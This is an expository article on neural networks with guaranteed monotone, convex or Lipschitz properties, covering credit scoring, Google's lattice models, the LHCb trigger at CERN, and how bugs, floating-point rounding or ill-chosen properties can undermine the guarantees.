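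FICO's construction is close to those that use non-negative weights. For inputs with polarity $+1$, a hidden unit with polarity $-1$ acts like one with non-negative weights and a point-reflected activation, as in the networks with non-positive weights. With ReLU, the network could therefore combine convex and concave units and avoid the ReLU trap. With a point-symmetric activation such as the hyperbolic tangent, the reflection changes nothing. FICO specifies only that its activations are monotone.

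FICO also claims, incorrectly, that training by gradient descent "guarantees the best fit model". A network's training error is generally a non-convex function of its weights, so gradient descent can stop at a model that isn't the best fit.

The article is weak evidence of deployment because FICO presents the networks as something it is bringing to the market and names no lender that uses them. FICO also gives no comparison with an unconstrained network. A lender could make that comparison by scoring the same applications with both networks, then improving one input at a time and counting how often the unconstrained network's score falls.

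Lenders can also get a monotone score from gradient-boosted trees with monotone constraints. The case for a constrained network therefore depends on its being more accurate or easier to explain than those trees, but FICO's article compares its networks only with scorecards.

### Ranking and recommendation at Google

Narayan and Zhao, of the Google team behind the software library TensorFlow Lattice, point out that developers may train a ranking model on clicks on top-ranked recommendations and then apply it to every user and item. The model may behave strangely on items that the previous system ranked low, because it has little data on them, but a monotonicity constraint still applies to those items.

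Their law-school example shows the same problem with public data. An ordinary neural network and a boosted-tree model each learned to use grades and admission test scores to predict whether someone would pass the bar exam. In some regions, both models predicted a lower chance of passing for better grades or test scores. The data included few students who didn't have both high grades and high test scores, so the models had little evidence about them.

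In a lattice, the designer can also make a coffee shop's average rating count for more when many reviews support it. Let $\theta_{rn}$ be the value at a corner of a lattice, with $r=1$ for a high rating and $n=1$ for many reviews. Narayan and Zhao write this "trust" constraint as

$$\theta_{11}>\theta_{10}>\theta_{00}>\theta_{01}.$$

For example, the four values could be 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. A high rating then adds 0.8 to a shop's score if the shop has many reviews, but only 0.2 if it has few.

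Narayan and Zhao also suggest that the recommendation might rise with the number of reviews. That would require $\theta_{01}\ge\theta_{00}$, which contradicts the trust constraint. In the example, more reviews lower the score of a badly rated shop from 0.4 to 0.1. Both requirements sound sensible, but no model can satisfy both.

The law-school and coffee-shop models are illustrations, but Narayan and Zhao also show the output of a lattice model that Google used internally. The model has two inputs and is monotonic in one of them. They don't name the product or report how the model performed. When they wrote, the team was still extending the library.

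The data sets in the deep-lattice paper are closer to production. Seungil You and colleagues, all at Google, took three tasks from "a large internet services company", whose product groups chose the monotonicity constraints. The table compares the deep lattice network that did best on validation data with the older ensemble of small lattices. The test results are given as accuracy for user intent and usefulness, and as mean squared error for rater scores.

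| Task | Training examples | Inputs (monotone) | Deep lattice network: test result | Parameters | Ensemble: test result | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying what a user wants | 241,325 | 49 (19) | 72.48% | 27,903 | 72.01% | 15,840 |
| Predicting raters' scores for a result | 1,565,468 | 10 (10) | 1.2096 | 81,601 | 1.2109 | 1,980 |
| Deciding whether a result is useful | 62,220 | 9 (9) | 65.26% | 81,051 | 65.13% | 9,920 |

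Seungil You and colleagues write that earlier work on monotone neural networks had used at most ten inputs and a few thousand training examples. Their experiments show that monotone models can handle far larger data sets.

The gain from depth is less clear. On user intent, the deep network's lead of 0.47 points is about 830 more correct answers among 176,792 test examples, which is unlikely to be chance. On usefulness, its lead of 0.13 points is small compared with the standard error of about 0.5 points for each accuracy. For rater scores, the deep network has 41 times as many parameters, but its error is only 0.1% lower. A ranking system may have to score many results for every query, so the smaller model could be the better choice there.

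You and colleagues compared only monotone models, and they don't report whether any of these reached users or changed what users did.

### Filtering collisions at CERN

The LHCb experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider studies particles that contain beauty or charm quarks. Its detector produces far more data than anyone can store, so a system called the *trigger* decides in real time which collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest. In the current data-taking period, Run 3, the trigger runs entirely in software. *Real-time lepton identification at LHCb in Run 3 using Lipschitz neural networks* (Casais Vidal, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage that runs on graphics processors and receives about 30 million events, or 5 terabytes of data, per second. It passes about a million events per second to a second stage on ordinary processors, which keeps about 100,000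 of them.

One part of the second stage, the topological trigger, looks for particles with a beauty quark. These live for about a trillionth of a second and typically fly about a centimetre before they decay, so their decay products start some distance from the collision. The products also tend to have a large momentum perpendicular to the beam. The ordinary network that Nolte and colleagues tested rejected decays far from the collision, probably because faulty measurements also produce extreme values and many of these are labelled as background in the training data. Physicists need a monotone classifier because they can't include unknown physics in the training data.

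LHCb physicists require the score to rise with both the smallest transverse momentum among the tracks and a measure of how clearly the tracks miss the collision point (Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues, 2026, *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes in the LHCb topological b*). For candidates with three tracks, they also required it to rise with the total transverse momentum in data from 2022 to 2024, but dropped this requirement for later data.

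The classifier must also tolerate small changes in the detector and errors in the simulation that produced its training data. LHCb sets the score threshold so that the accepted events fit the available storage bandwidth. If the score has a Lipschitz constant of $K$ in the 1-norm, and a change in the detector shifts a candidate's inputs by a total of $\delta$, the score changes by at most $K\delta$. The decision can therefore change only for candidates whose scores are within $K\delta$ of the threshold. With $K=2$ and $\delta=0.01$, this margin is 0.02. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023), in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system*, expect this bound to make it easier to estimate how instabilities affect later measurements.

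Nolte and colleagues' network is Lipschitz-bounded, and an added linear term makes it monotonic. They found that monotone boosted trees also worked in a simplified version of the task, but the trees' jagged decision boundary can cause problems when physicists analyse the data later.

LHCb used boosted trees for this trigger before Run 3. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that the monotone network performs better than those trees while meeting the stricter limits on bandwidth and delay. Comparing a neural network with boosted trees doesn't isolate the effect of the constraints.

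### Lifetimes that the network cannot see

Four years into Run 3, the topological trigger still lost too many long-lived particles. The average number of visible collisions per proton bunch crossing has risen from 1.1 in earlier runs to 5.3. Albrecht and colleagues explain that the software can now combine tracks from different collisions into a false candidate. Such a candidate can appear to have flown a long way, which makes its measured lifetime too long. At long lifetimes, false candidates outnumber real ones, so the network learns to give low scores to all candidates in that range.

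This doesn't violate the theorem, because lifetime isn't an input to the network. The score must rise with the smallest measure of how far the tracks miss the collision point, which is only a rough substitute for lifetime. The three-track network doesn't constrain other inputs that grow with lifetime, such as the quality of the flight distance, so the score may fall when they rise.

Albrecht and colleagues therefore added a soft constraint to the guarantee, testing two penalties on the dependence between score and lifetime. *Distance correlation* penalizes any kind of dependence. *Moment decomposition*, in the version they used, allows the score to rise steeply at short lifetimes so that the trigger can reject particles that come straight from the collision.

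The table shows the change in the share of particles correctly selected, in percentage points, for each additional picosecond of lifetime. It covers simulated decays with lifetimes longer than 4 picoseconds. All versions used the same output bandwidth.

| Training loss | Two-track candidates | Three-track candidates |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −2.5 ± 0.4 | −2.2 ± 0.3 |
| Distance correlation | −1.3 ± 0.5 | −0.9 ± 0.1 |
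| Moment decomposition | −1.1 ± 0.2 | −0.7 ± 0.6 |

Both penalties reduced the loss by about half or more, and the difference between their slopes is within the uncertainties. Moment decomposition also gives a higher efficiency than distance correlation for two-track candidates. In the fitted lines, the efficiency at 4 picoseconds is about 61% both without a penalty and with moment decomposition, but 58% with distance correlation. At 8 picoseconds, it is about 51% without a penalty, 57% with moment decomposition and 53% with distance correlation. Albrecht and colleagues tested these versions only in simulation and don't report that LHCb has put them into use.

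### A comparison with unconstrained networks

LHCb also uses Lipschitz-bounded networks, without a monotonicity constraint, to identify muons and electrons in the first stage of the trigger. Casais Vidal and colleagues report that each network has about 500 parameters and takes up less than 1% of the processing time. Before training, they take logarithms of most of the inputs and rescale all of them. For the inputs in logarithmic form, the Lipschitz bound therefore limits the effect of proportional changes, so the limit for a 10% increase is the same whether the original value was large or small.

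At the same false-positive rate, the muon network finds up to 1.3 times as many muons as the older method, which applies a threshold to a single quantity. The new network finds 69% of low-momentum electrons, compared with 12% for the older method. These gains come from combining several measurements in a network, so an unconstrained network would presumably achieve them too.

To test the constraint's effect, Casais Vidal and colleagues trained otherwise identical networks with bounds too loose to have any practical effect. Under normal conditions, the constrained and unconstrained networks performed equally well. The physicists then distorted the simulated detector. With two muon stations shifted by 20 mm in opposite directions, the constrained network found 83% of muons and the unconstrained one 75%. With electron showers 30% wider, the figures were 81% and 76%.

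The constraint thus caused no measurable loss of performance and helped under severe distortion. But the physicists don't expect shifts as large as 20 mm during data taking, and small distortions barely affected either network. The muon stations may therefore never need the bound.

Casais Vidal and colleagues write that the networks "have been running stably in production", but all their published results come from simulation. They don't report how often real detector changes would have caused an unconstrained network to fail. They chose the smallest Lipschitz constants that didn't reduce performance under normal conditions. Tighter bounds would protect better against large distortions but make the networks less accurate under normal conditions. That may be worthwhile at the planned High-Luminosity LHC, where the team expects the detector's response to degrade significantly during data taking.

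## When the code breaks the guarantee or the property is the wrong one

The theorems about monotone, convex and Lipschitz-bounded networks concern formulas and real numbers, but a bank or laboratory runs a program, which may contain bugs and rounds almost every number it computes. Even a flawless program can guarantee a property that is false for the task or doesn't cover the cases that matter.

### Faults in a reference certifier

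The GloRo method (Leino et al., 2021) trains Lipschitz-bounded classifiers and certifies their predictions. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) describes three faults in its reference code. The first made the computed Lipschitz constant far too small for some networks with small weights. The second made the code certify a prediction at any radius when all classes had the same score, although such an input lies exactly on a decision boundary. The third was a rounding error that made the computed Lipschitz constant zero for extremely small weights, so the code certified every prediction.

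To demonstrate the first fault, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary classifier for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and rescaled its weights without meaningfully changing its Lipschitz constants. GloRo's code reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test images were correctly classified and certified at a radius of 1.58. But they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified images. (Brau and colleagues write that the share with adversarial examples was greater than 98.42%, which doesn't match this count.) Anyone who downloaded such a network and checked it with this code would have thought it was very robust.

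Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a language in which the programmer states what each routine must do and a tool proves that the code does it for every input. The proof shows that if the program certifies a prediction, no input within the radius gets a different class. This proof assumes a few facts of linear algebra as axioms. The certifier computes with exact fractions, so it makes no uncontrolled rounding errors.

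At a radius of 0.3, the verified program certified 95.74% of MNIST predictions, almost the same as the 95.76% that GloRo's code certified on the same network. Each prediction takes about 8 milliseconds, but the program must first bound the network's Lipschitz constants, which is slow because it uses exact fractions. This took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for one trained on CIFAR-10. The program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

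### Bounding the norm from above

GloRo estimates the spectral norm of each layer by power iteration, which can produce false certificates even in a program without bugs. Each estimate is the factor by which the layer's matrix stretches one vector. The norm is the largest such factor, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Since the certified radius is inversely proportional to the Lipschitz constant, an estimate that is too low makes the radius too large. If the estimates for ten layers are each 1% too low, every radius is 10.6% too large.

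The error can also be much larger. For $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, an iteration that starts along $(0,1)$ stays in that direction and always returns 0.5 instead of 2, so the radius is four times too large. A random start makes this exact case very unlikely, but no fixed number of rounds guarantees a good estimate.

Tobler and colleagues use *Gram iteration* instead, which approaches the norm from above. It starts with $M_0=W$ and repeats $M_{i+1}=M_i^\top M_i$. Each step squares the spectral norm, and the spectral norm of a matrix is never larger than its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. After $n$ steps,

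$$\|W\|^{2^n}=\|M_n\|\le\|M_n\|_F,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \|W\|\le\|M_n\|_F^{1/2^n}.$$

For $\mathrm{diag}(2,\,0.5)$, the bounds after zero, one and two steps are 2.062, 2.002 and 2.000004. Stopping early gives a norm that is too high and certificates that are too small, which is safe. The matrix entries would soon become enormous, so the Dafny program rescales and shortens them at every step and adds an upper bound on the resulting error.

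### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof still assumes that the network itself computes with real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested whether this matters. Lipschitz certificates are conservative, so their margin might have been large enough to cover the rounding error.

A verified program can certify a radius that does not hold for the network as it runs in floating-point arithmetic. For each of three networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found 30 pairs of inputs that the network classified differently, even though the program had certified one input at a radius that covered the other. These radii were tiny, between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, but in 16-bit arithmetic they were up to 0.009. At the usual radii, he searched for counterexamples among ordinary images with whole-number pixel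 values and found none for the normally trained networks.

Murray then altered the networks by adding large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors in a computer. The altered MNIST network was still 98.33% accurate, and the verified program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of the certified images, Murray found an image within that radius that the network classified differently. For the altered CIFAR-10 network, he refuted 7.9% of the certificates. His search could miss counterexamples, so the true shares may be higher.

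A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because a function with rounding has no finite Lipschitz constant. If a program rounds to whole numbers, the inputs 0.499 and 0.501 give 0 and 1, which is a slope of 500, and closer inputs give steeper slopes. Murray therefore bounds the rounding error separately. Let $m$ be the exact gap between two scores, $\hat m$ the computed gap, and $K$ the Lipschitz constant of $m$. Suppose that $\hat m$ differs from $m$ by at most $E_0$ at the image $x$, and by at most $E_\varepsilon$ anywhere within a distance $\varepsilon$. For every $x'$ within that distance,

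$$\hat m(x')\ge m(x')-E_\varepsilon\ge m(x)-K\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon\ge\hat m(x)-E_0-K\varepsilon-E_\varepsilon.$$

If the last expression is positive for every competing class, the prediction is stable in the arithmetic the computer actually uses. With $K=\sqrt2$, a computed gap of 0.42 and a radius of 72/255, the two rounding errors must total less than about 0.021.

To find $E_0$ and $E_\varepsilon$, Murray goes through the network layer by layer. Each layer amplifies the error it receives by at most roughly its spectral norm, and adds a new error proportional to the size of the numbers it handles. The altered networks have huge hidden values, so their error bounds are large. His program rejected every certificate for which he had a counterexample. Certified accuracy fell only a little except on CIFAR-10, where comparing the network's results with a 64-bit run recovered most of the loss.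 Murray proved the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that applies it is unverified Python, so a bug could still produce a false certificate.

Post-hoc verifiers have the same weakness, and complete ones lack the conservative slack that can mask it. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error (2020)* is an early work on the problem. *Getting a-Round Guarantees (2022)* reports adversarial inputs inside the certified radii of linear classifiers and verified networks, and proposes interval arithmetic with outward rounding as a remedy. This protects the verifier's calculation, but the deployed network may round differently. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that detect the order and precision of a machine's operations and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable.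 These networks are deliberate attacks, so they don't show how often a network trained without such intent would invalidate a proof.

### Low precision and unit tests

Lipschitz-bounded networks are especially vulnerable to rounding when they use short number formats to save time. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. The matrix for a rotation by 0.03 radians has entries of 0.99955 and 0.03, but bfloat16 rounds the first to 1. A program that stored the matrix this way would stretch every vector by 0.045%, or by 1.4% over 32 such layers. Truncating the exponential series causes a far smaller error at this angle.

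Brau and colleagues conclude that the validity of LipNeXt's constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, not just of the certification step. A designer can remove the dependence on training by computing upper bounds on the norms of the final weights and using the product of those bounds in the certificate. Predictions computed in a low-precision format are harder to certify, because Murray's bounds on the rounding error become too large to be useful at 16 bits, even in a format with three more bits of precision than bfloat16.

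Tests can catch larger mistakes. In their Orthogonium library, Boissin and colleagues corrected the HouseHolder activation, which lacked a factor of $1/\sqrt2$. In a network with ten such activations, the Lipschitz bound would be too low by a factor of up to 32. They found the error by differentiating the activation at random inputs and computing the singular values. For convolutions, they build the full matrix on small images and compute its singular values exactly, then use these values to check a faster method that also works on large images.

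Their tests accept errors of 0.0001 to 0.005 in the singular values, depending on the method. If 20 layers each had a norm of 1.005, every layer could pass while the network's Lipschitz constant reached 1.105. A unit test also covers only the settings and inputs that its author chose, whereas the Dafny proof covers all of them.

### Why monotonicity can survive rounding

Rounding to the nearest available number is itself a monotone function. If $a\le b$, the rounded value of $a$ can't exceed the rounded value of $b$, though the two may become equal. Write $\mathrm{rd}$ for rounding. For a weight $w\ge0$ and inputs $x\le x'$,

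$$wx\le wx'\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{rd}(wx)\le\mathrm{rd}(wx').$$

The same holds for addition. If $s\le s'$ and $p\le p'$, then $\mathrm{rd}(s+p)\le\mathrm{rd}(s'+p')$. A computer evaluates a layer as a sequence of products and sums, followed by an activation. If every operation is monotone, so is their composition. A network with non-negative weights is therefore exactly monotone in floating-point arithmetic, however coarse the rounding. Compressing the weights to a shorter format also preserves monotonicity, since rounding never makes a non-negative number negative.

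This argument holds only if the program adds the terms in the same order for every applicant. Suppose it rounds each result to three significant digits. Adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 both times, but adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Now suppose a better applicant has 0.45 in place of each 0.4. If the program adds the better applicant's terms from left to right but adds the other applicant's small terms first, the better applicant scores 100 and the other scores 101. Software for parallel processors may change the order depending on how many applicants it scores at once.

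The code for the activation must also be monotone. ReLU is safe because it only compares a number with zero. A library that approximates the sigmoid with different formulas on different intervals could produce a tiny drop where two formulas meet. Finally, no value may overflow, because adding positive and negative infinity gives NaN, which can't be ordered relative to other outputs.

Other monotone designs lose this protection because they rely on terms that move in opposite directions. A lattice with one input computes $(1-x)\theta_0+x\theta_1$. Suppose both corner values are 0.33 and the program keeps two digits, rounding ties to the even digit as is usual. At $x=0$ the output is 0.33. At $x=0.5$ each product is 0.165, which rounds to 0.16, so the output falls to 0.32. A Lipschitz-bounded network plus a linear term can fail in the same way where the network's slope is close to $-\lambda$.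 With 32-bit numbers such drops are usually tiny, but they can still push an applicant's score below a cut-off.

Convexity fails even for the simplest program. Rounding turns the straight line $f(x)=x$ into a staircase. With whole numbers, the values at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 are 0, 1 and 1, so the value at the midpoint exceeds the average of the other two. The violation is limited, however. If the computed function $\hat f$ is never more than $\eta$ away from a convex function $f$, then

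$$\hat f\Big(\frac{x+y}2\Big)\le f\Big(\frac{x+y}2\Big)+\eta\le\frac{f(x)+f(y)}2+\eta\le\frac{\hat f(x)+\hat f(y)}2+2\eta.$$

For a planner, $\eta$ adds to the model's prediction error, which is usually far larger, so rounding matters little to a controller that uses a convex model to save energy. It matters more for a certificate, which is a guarantee that no counterexample exists.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

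Better arithmetic doesn't help if the property is unsuitable. On CIFAR-10, the verified program of Tobler and colleagues certified 46.12% of the test predictions at a radius of 0.141, but only 35.95% were both certified and correct. About 22% of the certificates therefore guaranteed that a wrong prediction would stay the same under small changes to the input.

Euclidean distance is also a poor measure of how small a change looks to people. Suppose a digit is a vertical white stroke on black, 20 pixels tall and one pixel wide. Rotating it by six degrees about its centre moves its ends sideways by about one pixel. If half of the stroke's pixels move by one position, 20 pixel values switch between black and white, a distance of $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$. That is about 15 times the certified radius of 0.3, although nobody would read the digit differently.

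A large radius creates the opposite problem. A distance of 1.58 is enough to change ten pixels by half the range from black to white, which in some handwriting might close the open side of a 3 and make it look like an 8. A classifier certified at that radius would still have to answer 3, just as a text classifier certified for one edit must ignore the difference between "now" and "not".

A monotone score can still treat two districts differently, because monotonicity only constrains how the scores of applicants who are identical in every other input compare. A monotone model can also pass on bias in its data. Suppose two people each commit the same four offences, but the police record two for the first person and one for the second. If a model predicts risk from recorded offences alone and must rise with them, it can never give the first person a lower risk than the second. Using this constraint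 assumes that recorded offences measure behaviour, which the theorem doesn't establish.

The harm is different when the property is false for the function that the network has to learn. Deschatre and Warin tested this by fitting their convex Kolmogorov–Arnold networks to functions that aren't convex. One was

$$f(x_1,x_2)=1+2x_1+2x_2+x_1^2-0.5x_2^2,$$

which curves upward in $x_1$ and downward in $x_2$. The error was concentrated along $x_2$, and its shape suggested that the network had replaced the downward curvature with zero.

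The version with one input, $1+2x-0.5x^2$, shows how large such an error can be. If the inputs are spread evenly between $-2$ and 2, the convex function with the smallest mean squared error is the straight line $2x+\frac13$. The line is 0.67 too low at $x=0$ and 1.33 too high at both ends.

A planner may choose the worst action if it relies on a convex model of a penalty that isn't convex. Suppose a drone can pass an obstacle on the left or right with a penalty of 1, while flying straight ahead has a penalty of 100. A convex model that predicts the penalties of both detours correctly must assign a penalty of 1 or less to the path halfway between them, which is straight ahead. The planner would still find the model's global minimum, as guaranteed, but that minimum may be the path into the obstacle.

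False monotonicity can be harder to notice. If a constraint has the wrong sign for everyone, as in the experiments with boosted trees in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, an ordinary test will usually reveal the loss of accuracy. But a constraint can also be right for most people and wrong for a small group. Suppose a disease affects 20% of underweight people, 10% of people of normal weight and 20% of overweight people, who make up 2%, 78% and 20% of the patients. If the predicted risk may never fall as weight rises, the closest fit gives the first two groups the same risk:

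$$\frac{2\cdot20\%+78\cdot10\%}{80}=10.25\%.$$

The model's prediction is off by a quarter of a point for people of normal weight, but for underweight patients it predicts half the actual risk. There are so few of them that this error hardly affects average accuracy.

### Correcting a stated property

Defenders of built-in properties can reply that people can at least dispute a stated property. A doctor can read "risk never falls as weight rises" and reject it without knowing anything about neural networks. An ordinary network may make the same mistake about underweight patients, for instance because its training data included too few of them, but there is no written statement of the mistake for a doctor to reject.

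The designer can also test the claim by training a second model without the constraint and comparing the two for each group of patients. If the constrained model is consistently wrong in one region, the errors may show which assumption is false. In Deschatre and Warin's test, the errors pointed to the one input in which the function wasn't convex. Changing a monotonicity requirement is usually easy, since it takes one new indicator and another training run. The physicists at LHCb, for example, later dropped one of the requirements for their three-track classifier.

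This reply assumes that the people affected can see the list of properties and the results for their own group, but a rejected borrower normally sees neither. Even a published Lipschitz bound is hard to dispute, because few people can judge whether a Euclidean distance of 0.141 is the right amount of stability for a photograph.
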